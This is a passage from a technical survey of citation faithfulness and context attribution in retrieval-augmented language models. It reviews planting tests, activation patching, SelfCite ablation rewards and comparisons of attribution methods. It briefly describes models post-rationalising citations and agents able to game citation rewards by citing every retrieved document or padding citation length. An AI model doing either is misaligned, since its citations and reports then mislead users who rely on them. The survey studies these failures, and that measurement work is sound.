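| Relevant according to the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
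| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

According to the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is the share of altered documents that the model cited, not the share of its original citations that were unfaithful. Command R+ cites about three documents per statement on average, so it can easily add an altered document and keep its original citations.

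The planted words might also have turned the altered document into real evidence. To check this, Wallat and colleagues took the cases where the model had cited an altered document and gave it only that document. It produced the original words 14–21% of the time, compared with at least 30% when it had only the documents it first cited. Most altered documents therefore probably did not contain the claim. The check is noisy, though, because the model usually failed to reproduce the original words even from the original documents.

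### Adding a control

An altered document might attract citations for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore ran each case without the words as well and subtracted:

attributable rate = share cited with the planted words − share cited without them

They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and required exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage could gain a citation only by displacing the original one. From each sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and added them to another passage. In one case, the model correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The citation moved to the plot summary, although the article about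 Ledger was still in the context.

In the main variant, the planted words go into a retrieved passage that the sentence did not cite. The control removes them, which restores the original prompt exactly. Because the model always chose its most likely token, the control run repeats the original answer, where the sentence does not cite that passage. The control rate is therefore zero, and the planted words account for the whole measured rate.

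| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (questions with many answers) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia passages) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The last three columns show search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. No agent had a significantly lower rate than the original model. R-Search had a higher rate on all four datasets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so a smaller improvement could have gone undetected.

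This result is unsurprising, because an agent received the full reward for a right answer even if it cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents five fixed passages instead of letting them search, so citations might behave differently in normal use.

Another variant plants the words in a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. The new answers cited these passages 79–90% of the time. These high rates are not strong evidence of post-rationalisation, because the count accepts a citation anywhere in the answer, and Khan and Bhuyan selected the passages because the original answers cited them. The rate without the planted words is therefore 100% by construction, and planting them lowered it by 10 to 21 points.

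A stricter count includes only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the words. The control rate is then almost zero, and the attributable rate is 11–20%. Only RAGTruth had enough suitable questions for a reliable estimate, which was 10.6%. Wallat and colleagues' 55% for the same kind of document avoids the selection problem because they counted only citations for the planted words.

The third variant replaces one passage with a passage from an unrelated question and plants the words there. The control for this variant required new runs because the replacement itself might change the citations. Without the planted words, the four models together cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases. The control therefore showed that one count was misleading, but the main effect remained.

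### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan describe about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia datasets as unfaithful. In the Batman case, the new citation is certainly wrong, since the plot summary does not support a claim about Heath Ledger. This does not show that the original citation was wrong.

Suppose the model writes "Anna Berg was born in Norway [2]", and the citation moves to P3 after we add "was born in Norway" to that passage. This planting test doesn't show whether P2 caused the claim. To find out, we can delete P2 from the original context and measure the sentence's probability. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.05, P2 caused the claim and the original citation was faithful, even though a few planted words moved it. If it stays at 0.90, the model probably knew the answer already, and the citation was post-rationalised.

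A citation that stays in place is also inconclusive. A model could answer from memory and then choose a supporting passage carefully enough to ignore the planted words. Its citation would be stable and correct but unfaithful, because the passage didn't cause the answer.

Khan and Bhuyan point out that the moved citations could also be read as the model following instructions. Their prompt told it to use only the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain the words of the claim. They did not check by hand how often this explains the moved citations.

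### How a model decides to cite

The planting tests suggest that models match citations to wording. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) applied *activation patching* to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what happens inside a model. This method runs the model on two nearly identical prompts, copies the output of one internal component from one run into the other, and measures how the model's next token changes.

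In their experiment, both prompts asked the same question, such as what the capital of Uganda is. One contained a document with the answer, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other contained an unrelated fact of the same form. After the answer, the model could open a citation with "[" or end the sentence with a full stop. Let L be the logit of "[" minus the logit of the full stop, where a logit is the score that a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. To measure how far a component can bring back a missing citation, they calculated

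patching score = (L after patching − L with the unrelated fact) / (L with the answer − L with the unrelated fact)

A score of 1 means that copying this one component fully restores the preference for citing, and 0 means that it has no effect.

Matching names played a large role in the citation. An early layer adds information to "Uganda" in the document, and this information then reaches "Uganda" in the question. Although the question was worded the same in both runs, copying the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or prevent the citation.

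Many components in layers 10 to 20 then contribute to the decision, and preventing a citation is much easier than producing one. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, while restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30%.

The representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not one of the strongest influences. If the model cited a document because the answer came from it, we would expect this representation to matter more. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that whether the model cites may depend on a shortcut that runs in parallel with producing the answer. But they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes may overlap.

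The design may also overstate how much name matching matters in practice. The unrelated facts were random sentences, presumably about other subjects, so the name alone could distinguish a useful document from a useless one. A document that contains the name but not the answer, such as "Uganda exports coffee", would show whether the model also checks for the answer. In the *Harbour Light* example, a model that relied only on names from the question would prefer P1 and P3, which contain the film's title, to P2, which gives the birthplace.

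Van Dort and Heuss also scaled the outputs of the components they had identified. Multiplying these outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations in the single-document test. Multiplying the outputs of a smaller set of components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.

The effect carried over only weakly to 6,808 HotpotQA questions with several documents. The share of answers that cited all the required documents and no others rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the count missed citations in other formats, such as "from Document 1". But with so few correct citations before or after the change, the experiment provides little evidence about how the model chooses among several documents.

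### Asking which document mattered most

A user can also ask the model which document influenced it. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested this with 200 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. The questions came from a dataset with about nine documents per question, some arguing for "yes" and some for "no". Llama-3.1-70B had to name the document whose removal would change its decision the most. Naphade checked its choice by leave-one-out, measuring the change in the probability of "yes".

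The model named the right document for only 26% of the questions. A random guess among nine documents would be right about 11% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but its reports are too unreliable to replace a removal test.

The test may make the model look worse than it is. On the full dataset, the documents reversed Llama-3.1-70B's answer for only 12% of the questions. For many questions, the most influential document may have had only slightly more influence than the next one. Search results on a controversial subject also repeat the same arguments, and leave-one-out gives each copy a low score.

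A model's plans for citing can be unreliable too. Command R+ lists the documents it will cite before it answers, but in Wallat and colleagues' tests, it cited only some of the listed documents in 522 of about 1,430 answers.

### Rewarding citations by ablation

If models don't reliably cite what they used, training can reward them for doing so. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, calculate the reward from two ablations. Removing the cited text should make the statement less likely, and keeping only the cited text should leave it about as likely as before:

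probability drop = log P(statement | full context) − log P(statement | context without the cited text)

probability hold = log P(statement | cited text only) − log P(statement | full context)

The reward is the sum of the two. The terms for the full context cancel, which leaves

reward = log P(statement | cited text only) − log P(statement | context without the cited text)

The calculation needs no human labels and no second model to judge the citations. For example, the *Harbour Light* model that needs both P1 and P2 gives "Norway" a probability of 0.90 when both are present and 0.10 otherwise.

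| Passages cited | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| P2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| P3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −2.20 |
| P1, P2 and P3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 |

The probability drop alone does not distinguish the first two rows, because removing P2 lowers the probability as much as removing both passages. The hold term does distinguish them, because P2 is not enough by itself. But the reward is the same in the first and last rows, so it does not penalize extra citations to irrelevant passages.

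Repeated facts cause a different problem. If the question asked only where Anna Berg was born, either P2 or P4 would be enough to answer it. Citing P2 alone would get no reward, because P4 would keep the answer likely after P2 was removed. The reward therefore favours citing every copy.

Chuang and colleagues use the reward in two ways. In *best-of-N sampling*, the model writes a statement, proposes ten lists of citations for it, and keeps the list with the highest reward. On average, about five of the ten lists are distinct, so scoring them takes about ten extra runs per statement, half on short texts. To limit the number of citations, the method excludes lists that cite more than 384 tokens, unless they cite only one sentence.

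The other use is *preference training*, which teaches the model to prefer the selected citations to its original ones. After training, the model can write better citations in a single pass. The selected citations tend to be slightly longer, so a model can learn to write longer citations instead of learning where to cite. Chuang and colleagues therefore added random nearby sentences to rejected citations that were shorter than the selected ones.

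On HotpotQA, training with this correction raised the citation score from 64.1 to 71.5. Without it, training lowered the score to 60.5, as the citations almost doubled in length.

The main test was LongBench-Cite, a set of long-document tasks including question answering and summarisation. Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to cite sentences. The score below is citation F1, which is high when the citations fully support the statements and include little text that doesn't support them.

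| System | Citation F1 | Average citation length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted to cite | 65.6 | 220 |
| ContextCite on Llama-3.1-8B, 256 ablations | 68.9 | 101 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 84 |
| LongCite-8B with best-of-N sampling | 77.5 | 93 |
| LongCite-8B with preference training | 77.9 | 106 |
| LongCite-8B with both | 79.1 | 95 |

The answers were about as accurate as before. The method also worked without LongCite's labelled examples. A model that first learned to cite from ContextCite's scores improved from 65.7 to 71.5 with preference training and best-of-N sampling.

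GPT-4o judged these citations by whether they supported the statements. The results therefore show that rewarding influence improves support, but they don't measure how much more often the citations point to the passages the model used. ContextCite's lower score likewise doesn't mean that it found the wrong causes. One weakness of the reward, as of all removal scores, is that it shrinks when the model can write the statement from prior knowledge.

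Anyone with access to token probabilities can use the same two ablations to check an existing citation. This takes two runs per claim, but it tests only the passages the model cited and may miss others that influenced the claim.

### Training methods since SelfCite

Most later methods reward support, or only one part of what Chuang and colleagues measure. *REFACT* (2026) trains models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to cite facts from a long context as they reason. One of its rewards depends on whether the cited content is enough to answer the question, much like probability hold. Adding this reward gave the best average performance for both models. But a test of sufficiency cannot detect a citation the model did not need, because a passage can be enough to answer a question that the model could answer without it.

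Other methods use a second language model as a judge. In *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, the judge gives each cited claim 1 point if the cited text fully supports it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adds a penalty for irrelevant citations, because a search agent could otherwise raise its score by citing every document it retrieved. Post-rationalised citations can get the full point from such a judge, since the cited text supports the claim.

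An ordinary citation marker such as [2] has no built-in connection with the content of the second document. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a single token whose embedding is the average of the embeddings of all the tokens in that document. As the model writes, a small classifier determines when a citation is due, and the model then picks the document whose average embedding best matches its internal state.

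On three datasets, this improved citation quality by an average of 5.8% and answer correctness by 17.4% over an earlier training method. Citation quality again means how well the cited documents support the answer. If the model has just written a fact from memory, choosing the document that best matches its state could also produce a post-rationalised citation.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using their planting test as a training signal. During training, the system would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage and penalise the model if its citation moved to that passage. This penalty needs no judge and would discourage the model from choosing citations by matching words. But a model could learn to ignore planted words and still cite passages it did not use, so it would be sensible to combine the penalty with an ablation reward.

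### Marking what came from prior knowledge

A model that answers from memory has no correct passage to cite. Wallat and colleagues argue that it should omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. Many evaluations discourage this, because they count a sentence without a citation as a failure.

*Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents IntrAlign, a method for training models to cite both documents and their own knowledge. The model first reviews both sources, then lists its references, and finally writes the answer. It quotes documents exactly and gives a confidence score for each statement it cites from memory.

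In one example from the paper, the model is asked for the capital of the country where politicians signed the Treaty on European Union. It quotes a document showing that the treaty was signed in Maastricht, in the Netherlands. It then adds from memory, with a confidence of 0.8, that the country's capital is Amsterdam. The reader can see that the quoted document supports the location of the signing but not the capital.

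The researchers created the confidence scores for training by having the model write several short texts from memory for each question and calculating the share that contained the correct answer. GPT-4o then wrote example responses in the required format, and the researchers kept those with correct answers and supported citations.

When the documents did not contain the answer but the model knew it, the training raised accuracy from 49% with prompting alone to 62% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 57% to 76% for Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3.1-8B gained more, from 48% to 69%, when the documents contained the answer and the model did not know it.

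The label "from memory" can be wrong too. Shen and colleagues looked at questions that the model could not answer without the documents. If it still listed the answer as its own knowledge, it had probably reworded a document. After training, 5.4% of the 8-billion-parameter model's references to its own knowledge were of this kind, as were 10.5% of the larger model's. With prompting alone, the figures were 14.3% and 11.1%.

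A simple way to check this label is to remove the documents and the model's own reference together. If the claim came from memory, the model should be about as likely to make it as before.

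## Testing whether the scores can be trusted

A method such as ContextCite returns a score for every source, even when its linear model fits the answer badly. Anyone who can run ablations can check the fit by comparing the claim's probability as predicted by the scores with its actual probability, using ablations that were not used to fit the model.

### Held-out ablations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few ablations for this purpose. A user could proceed as follows:

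1. Run the model on 48 random ablations.
2. Fit the scores to 32 of them.
3. Use the fitted model to predict the claim's log-odds under the other 16.
4. Compare the predictions with the actual results.

LDS compares only the order of the two lists. Kang and colleagues use R², which also takes account of the size of the errors:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − mean)²

An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and an R² of 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. R² requires predictions on the same scale as the results, so it suits ContextCite but not AT2, whose scores have no fixed scale.

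LDS measured on a few held-out ablations is only a rough estimate. If the predictions were unrelated to the results, LDS would have a standard deviation of 0.38 over 8 ablations and 0.26 over 16. Kang and colleagues used 10,000 test ablations per example, which is far too many for everyday use. An alternative that needs no extra runs of the model is to refit the regression several times, holding out a different group of ablations each time, until every ablation has been used as a test.

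Scores can pass the test and still be wrong about deletions from the full context, because a random ablation removes about half of the sources. In the *Harbour Light* example where P2 and P4 both give the birthplace, the linear fit over all eight combinations of P1, P2 and P4 has an LDS of 0.86 and an R² of 0.73. Yet it predicts that deleting P2 alone lowers the log-odds by 1.10, when this deletion has no effect. A user who cares about a particular deletion should therefore run that deletion too.

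### Why top-k drop and LDS favour certain methods

Researchers compare methods mainly by top-k drop and LDS. Both measures favour methods that score sources by the same kind of removal.

No method can beat exact leave-one-out at k = 1, because the top-1 drop is itself a leave-one-out score, but other methods can do better from k = 2 on. If two passages repeat the same fact, for example, leave-one-out may select neither, and a method that selects both gets a much larger top-2 drop.

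LDS favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to random ablations. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes another limit of LDS, found when tracing outputs to training data. If two models of how sources combine give each source the same individual score, LDS rates the models equally, even if one predicts joint effects much better. Testing predictions for each ablation directly is fairer to methods that estimate interactions, such as ProxySPEX.

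The results of removal tests also depend on how much text is removed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that these tests can penalise a method because its scores lead to a different amount of information being removed, and proposes a correction for the expected loss. Top-k drop has a similar weakness when sources differ in length, since more text is deleted for a method that gives long passages high scores. Deleting random sources of the same total length would provide a baseline.

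The ranking of methods also depends on whether a test evaluates attributions for the whole answer or for single tokens. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* evaluated them for each output token, and ContextCite and MIRAGE scored at most about half as well as LIME and Shapley-value methods. But for ContextCite and MIRAGE, the paper used one set of document scores per answer and applied it to every token. ContextCite can score single tokens, so its result reflects this setup as much as the method.

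### Four methods on the same datasets

In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues published a direct comparison of ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on three open-weight models. They used the validation sets of HotpotQA (7,410 questions) and CNN/DailyMail (13,368 articles), among others.

*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) works differently from the other three methods and never runs the model on a shortened context. It is designed to trace single words such as names, years and numbers. For every token in the context, it stores the model's internal state just before that token. To trace a word in the answer, it finds the stored states most similar to the state just before that word, and the tokens that followed those states vote on what comes next. A context token's score is its Shapley value in this vote. When the model is about to write "Norway" after "was born in", the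 nearest stored state is probably the one after "Anna Berg was born in", so "Norway" in P2 gets the credit.

The table shows the average fall in log-probability after removing the top source or the top five, along with LDS.

| Model | Method | HotpotQA: top-1 drop | Top-5 drop | LDS | CNN/DailyMail: top-1 drop | Top-5 drop | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ContextCite | 41.7 | 86.8 | 0.87 | 52.8 | 155.8 | 0.94 |
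| | AttriBoT | 23.3 | 31.8 | 0.76 | 52.5 | 141.2 | 0.85 |
| | TracLLM | 22.3 | 32.6 | 0.71 | 42.8 | 136.3 | 0.82 |
| | TokenShapley | 0.9 | 4.1 | 0.12 | 6.8 | 37.6 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | ContextCite | 45.2 | 92.2 | 0.87 | 51.9 | 150.5 | 0.94 |
| | AttriBoT | 92.2 | 126.4 | 0.85 | 104.9 | 278.3 | 0.87 |
| | TracLLM | 88.7 | 125.5 | 0.81 | 87.2 | 256.1 | 0.74 |
| | TokenShapley | 3.5 | 16.7 | 0.12 | 13.0 | 64.2 | 0.31 |
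| Qwen3-32B | ContextCite | 26.5 | 40.1 | 0.77 | 55.9 | 163.6 | 0.85 |
| | AttriBoT | 27.0 | 38.2 | 0.75 | 64.0 | 168.6 | 0.84 |
| | TracLLM | 25.8 | 38.5 | 0.73 | 49.1 | 151.5 | 0.71 |
| | TokenShapley | 1.2 | 5.5 | 0.11 | 14.5 | 69.6 | 0.33 |

ContextCite had the highest LDS on every model, as its design would suggest. By top-1 drop, it ranked first on Llama-3-8B, while AttriBoT ranked first on both Qwen models. TokenShapley ranked last throughout. Removal tests suit it poorly because its scores describe a vote among similar states, not the model's response to missing text. Trinh and colleagues also summed its token scores to rank whole segments, a use Xiao and colleagues did not design it for.

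The Llama-3-8B figures for HotpotQA need some caution. ContextCite's top-1 drop is almost twice AttriBoT's, which would be impossible if AttriBoT had computed exact leave-one-out scores for the same answers and sources. AttriBoT's use of approximation may explain part of this gap. But AttriBoT and TracLLM have nearly equal top-5 drops on each model, while ContextCite's is 2.7 times as large on Llama-3-8B and about a quarter smaller on Qwen3-8B. Removing five well-chosen sentences from a HotpotQA context usually removes most of the evidence, so good methods should have similar top-5 drops, as they do on Qwen3-32B. ContextCite may have traced different answers on the two smaller models, which would affect the drops because a longer answer's log-probability can fall further. Differences in set-up may therefore explain the change in ranking between models better than differences between the methods.

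### Sufficiency and necessity

Top-k drop and LDS both depend on the probability of the answer's exact wording. Trinh and colleagues add a test of whether the selected sources help the model to answer correctly. They measure its accuracy (acc) with no context, with the full context, with only the top k sources, and with everything except the top k:

gain = acc(full context) − acc(no context)

sufficiency = [acc(top k only) − acc(no context)] / gain

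necessity = [acc(full context) − acc(top k removed)] / gain

A sufficiency of 1 means that the top sources alone restore the full benefit of the context, and a necessity of 1 means that removing them eliminates it. The combined score is the square root of the product of the two values, so it is low if either is low. Both tests have long been used in work on explaining models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits DeYoung and colleagues with a version based on the model's prediction, in which the removal test is called "comprehensiveness". The reward in SelfCite combines the same two tests.

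Trinh and colleagues ran the accuracy test on 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six passages. For TracLLM on Llama-3-8B at k = 1, sufficiency was 0.50 and necessity 0.75, so the combined score was √(0.50 × 0.75) = 0.61. To illustrate with invented accuracies, if the full context raised the model's accuracy from 42% to 50%, the top passage alone would give 46% and the other five passages would give 44%.

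The two values can differ widely when passages overlap. On Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages had a sufficiency of 1.00 but a necessity of 0.44. The top three alone produced the whole gain, but the other three passages still produced 56% of it when the top three were removed.

TracLLM had the best combined score in seven of the nine combinations of model and k. Trinh and colleagues conclude that probability-based measures miss part of what makes an attribution good. They may well be right, but these results come from multiple-choice questions while the LDS results come from other datasets, so the task could also explain the difference in ranking.

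The Llama-3-8B results also look noisy. TracLLM's necessity fell from 0.75 at k = 1 to 0.38 at k = 2, so removing two passages did less damage than removing one. All 18 values of sufficiency and necessity for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM on this model are multiples of one eighth, rounded to two decimal places. We would expect this if the context had helped with a net total of only eight questions, or if it had raised accuracy by eight points and the researchers had rounded accuracies to whole percentages. In the first case, different results on a few questions could change the ranking of the methods.

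Accuracy is also an imperfect test of whether a passage caused an answer. If a distractor leads the model to a wrong answer, a good contributive method should rank the distractor first. Removing the distractor then raises accuracy, which lowers the method's necessity score even though the method found the cause. The test therefore works best on questions that the model answers correctly with the full context.

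### When the model already knows the answer

Trinh and colleagues are mainly concerned that a supporting passage can score near zero because the model has already learned the information in it. Their example is a documentation passage that correctly states that the command df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a software library. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had warned ContextCite users about the same behaviour.

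The model's prior knowledge acts like an extra copy of the passage that no ablation can remove, so we can't use the remedy for P2 and P4, which is to delete both copies together.

To measure the effect, Trinh and colleagues put knowledge into the model's weights. Three of the six passages for each question came from a collection of documents they fine-tuned the model on, and the other three from a collection they kept out of training. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When the models answered without any context, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

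They then ranked the passages with the original model and then with the fine-tuned one. They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap, which compares the first passage in both rankings, then the first two, the first three and so on. The first comparison counts for half of the result, and each later one for half as much as the one before. Identical rankings score 1. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 across the methods and models. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33, so in the worst cases (AttriBoT and TracLLM on Qwen3-8B), the rankings before and after training were almost unrelated.

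The scores of the three removal-based methods also fell after training, while TokenShapley's hardly changed. We would expect the fall, because a passage has less effect on a model that knows its contents. Lower scores may also explain the unstable rankings, since tiny differences decide the order if most scores are near zero.

Another test checked whether the scores could show which passages came from the training documents. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage counted as context if it had at least an equal share of the total score (one sixth), and as prior knowledge otherwise. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the classification also depended on how well the model could produce the response with no context. The best result was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing the threshold did not help.

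### Is a low score a fault?

Trinh and colleagues argue that a passage that helps to answer a question should get a high score whether or not the model could answer without it. They rightly worry that discarding low-scoring passages may remove the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

But the low score correctly measures influence. A score that stayed high would instead measure support, which an entailment test measures more directly.

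The near-chance result in the separation test has a similar explanation. Trinh and colleagues used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly with no context. The model may therefore need none of the six passages, including the three from outside its training data, in which case a correct removal score would be near zero for all of them. The test shows that these scores can't be used to tell where a passage's content was learned, but they may still measure the effect of removal accurately.

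A stronger objection to removal scores is that a model can use a passage it does not need, as it might use P1 in the *Harbour Light* question. Removal tests measure only whether the model needs the passage. Determining whether it uses the passage anyway requires evidence about its internal processing.

### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for pretraining

Only the developers know exactly what data most models were trained on, so fine-tuning is a reasonable way to control which facts a model has learned. But a fact learned this way may not affect the model's answers in the same way as one learned in pretraining.

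How well a model can use a fact it was trained on depends on the training data. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a fictional metal melts when cooled below −10 °C. After training on the same statement repeated in two formats, the models could often state a fact without being able to apply it. The share of answers that at least contained the relevant fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that answered the question. With 24 varied examples of each fact, the gap was 3 to 4 points. A model that can only recite a fact may still need the passage to answer a question that requires applying it, so its removal scores could stay higher than they would if it had ordinary prior knowledge of the fact.

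Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had more success with more varied text. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact, mixed with ordinary web pages. The model often applied the fact in related tasks and defended it when challenged, much as it would with real knowledge. Facts that contradict basic science, such as a false law of gravity, remained fragile.

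Training on a narrow subject can also change a model in ways unrelated to knowing a fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found signs of the training subject in models' internal states even while they processed unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data removed most of these signs. Such changes matter especially for TokenShapley, which computes its scores from internal states.

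Trinh and colleagues used documents that were more varied than a repeated sentence, but all of them were about cybersecurity. Fine-tuning a control model on unrelated documents would show how much of the change in rankings comes from training in general. Trinh and colleagues also describe the questions and answers in their separation test as drawn from the training data. If so, the model may have memorised some answers without learning the facts in the passages, in which case the jump to 96.8% would overstate its knowledge. These details might affect the exact figures, but they don't change the direction of the main result, which is that scores are lower for known facts.

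### Running the question without the context

The cheapest aid is one extra run with the context removed and the claim kept fixed. Comparing its effect with the highest single score helps to explain a low score:

| Effect of removing the whole context | Highest leave-one-out score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The claim depends on the top source |
| Large | Near zero | Several sources supply the same fact |
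| Near zero | Near zero | The model can write the claim without the context |
| Near zero | Large | The top source offsets a distractor |

In the last case, the model knows the answer, but the context contains a passage that suggests a different one. For example, without P2, P3 might lead a model that knows Anna Berg's birthplace to answer "Iceland".

A user without access to probabilities can ask the question without the context and see whether the answer stays the same. One attempt may not be enough, because a model can recall a fact under one wording but not another. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) tested each fact with three prompts and counted it as known if any of them produced the right name. By this standard, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled roughly half of the names sampled from Wikipedia.

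A model that can answer a question from memory may still use the passage it is given. We can test this by changing the fact in the passage, as Abbas and colleagues did with dates, and checking whether the answer changes. However, the model may not use an altered passage that contradicts what it learned in training.

### Reading the source from the model's internal state

Brink and colleagues avoid altering the passage. They train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal state as it answers and estimates whether the answer comes from the context or from memory. To get examples with a known source, they made sure that only one source was available:

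1. Choose a name in a Wikipedia passage and test whether the model knows it without the passage.
2. If the model knows the name, delete it from the passage, so that the model has to recall it.
3. If the model does not know the name, leave it in, so that the model has to read it.
4. Ask the model to complete a sentence with the name, and record its internal state in every layer.

This produced about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models. The main version of the probe takes a weighted average h of the layers' states and computes

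P(answer came from memory) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability, and training sets w, b and the layer weights.

On new Wikipedia examples, the probe reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.91 to 0.92 using the state at the first token of the answer, and 0.94 to 0.96 using the state at the last token of the name. A classifier given only the passage's text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain some, but not most, of the result.

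The probe was also 92% to nearly 100% accurate on questions from SQuAD, where the model needed the accompanying paragraph, and WebQuestions, which has no paragraphs. But it could have achieved this just by detecting whether there was a paragraph. Brink and colleagues therefore gave the model irrelevant paragraphs with questions that it could answer from memory. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory. When the irrelevant paragraph contained the words of the answer, the probe's score fell to 0.724, so matching words can mislead it. The score of a more complex probe fell to 0.541, close to guessing.

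*Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) trained an earlier probe on prompts that contradict the model's knowledge. The newer probe's training examples contained no contradictions, but it still scored a higher macro-F1 on prompts of that kind, at 0.77 to 0.81 compared with 0.64 to 0.76.

Brink and colleagues also looked at questions where either source was enough. The probe classified 87.1% of those answers as coming from the context. If that is right, models usually use the passage even when they don't need it, and many passages with removal scores near zero helped produce the answer. This would support Trinh and colleagues' complaint that removal scores miss real use. But the 87.1% figure is at best weak evidence, because the probe was not trained on such cases, and a paragraph that supports the answer normally contains the answer's words, which is the feature that misled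 the probe in the test with irrelevant paragraphs.

A probe needs access to the model's internal states, and each model needs its own probe. Brink and colleagues found that theirs works well for short factual answers but performs poorly when the answer contains no clear name, which would include many summary sentences. The probe also doesn't identify which passage an answer came from. If it indicates that the answer came from the context but every passage has a low score, a sensible next step is to look for repeated facts and remove the copies together.

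## Using attribution to check whether an answer is grounded

A *grounded claim* is one that the context supports and that the model drew from the context. Checking for both requires removing passages to see which ones influenced the claim, then running an entailment check to see whether those passages support it.

A passage can influence an answer without supporting it, so influence alone doesn't show that the answer is grounded. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Phi-3-mini refused to summarise a Wikipedia article about Tupper Lake, New York. ContextCite traced the refusal mainly to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire.

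*From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) uses an attention-based attribution score to measure grounding in clinical summaries. In one example generated by Qwen3-8B, a supported sentence scored 0.027 and two partly supported ones scored 0.023 and 0.020. The scores rank the sentences correctly, but the gaps are small. A sentence that misstates a passage could also score as high as one that reports it correctly.

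Support alone doesn't show that an answer is grounded either. In another of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B wrote that the Australian politician Sir Robert William Askin represented the Liberal Party. The article connects him with the Liberals, so an entailment checker should accept the claim. But the highest ContextCite score for any sentence was 0.04, a change of about 4% in the odds. Either the model had learned his party in training, or the article mentions it so often that no single sentence has much effect.

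### The four combinations

| | The passage supports the claim | The passage does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The passage influenced the claim** | Probably grounded | Probably a misreading |
| **The passage did not influence the claim** | Prior knowledge or repeated evidence | Probably an unsupported addition, if this is true of every passage |

Both tests have to be applied to the same passages. Suppose P3 said that a Norwegian crew shot *Harbour Light* in Iceland, and the model answered "Norway" because the crew was Norwegian. P3 influenced the answer and P2 supports it, but the model was right only by luck.

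Checking only the influential passages can also make a supported answer look like a misreading. A model that takes the shortcut on the *Harbour Light* question depends on P2 and hardly at all on P1, but P2 alone does not entail that the film's director was born in Norway. It is therefore best to check the influential passages first and, if they do not support the answer, the whole context.

### From human judgement to automatic checkers

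In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues gave human annotators a set of criteria called AIS, short for "attributable to identified sources". An annotator first decides whether a statement makes sense in its context, then whether it would be right to say "According to this source, [statement]".

ALCE, a benchmark that Tianyu Gao and colleagues published in 2023, uses an entailment model to make this judgement automatically. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are entailed by their cited passages taken together. Citation precision falls when a cited passage doesn't entail the sentence by itself and the other cited passages entail it without that one.

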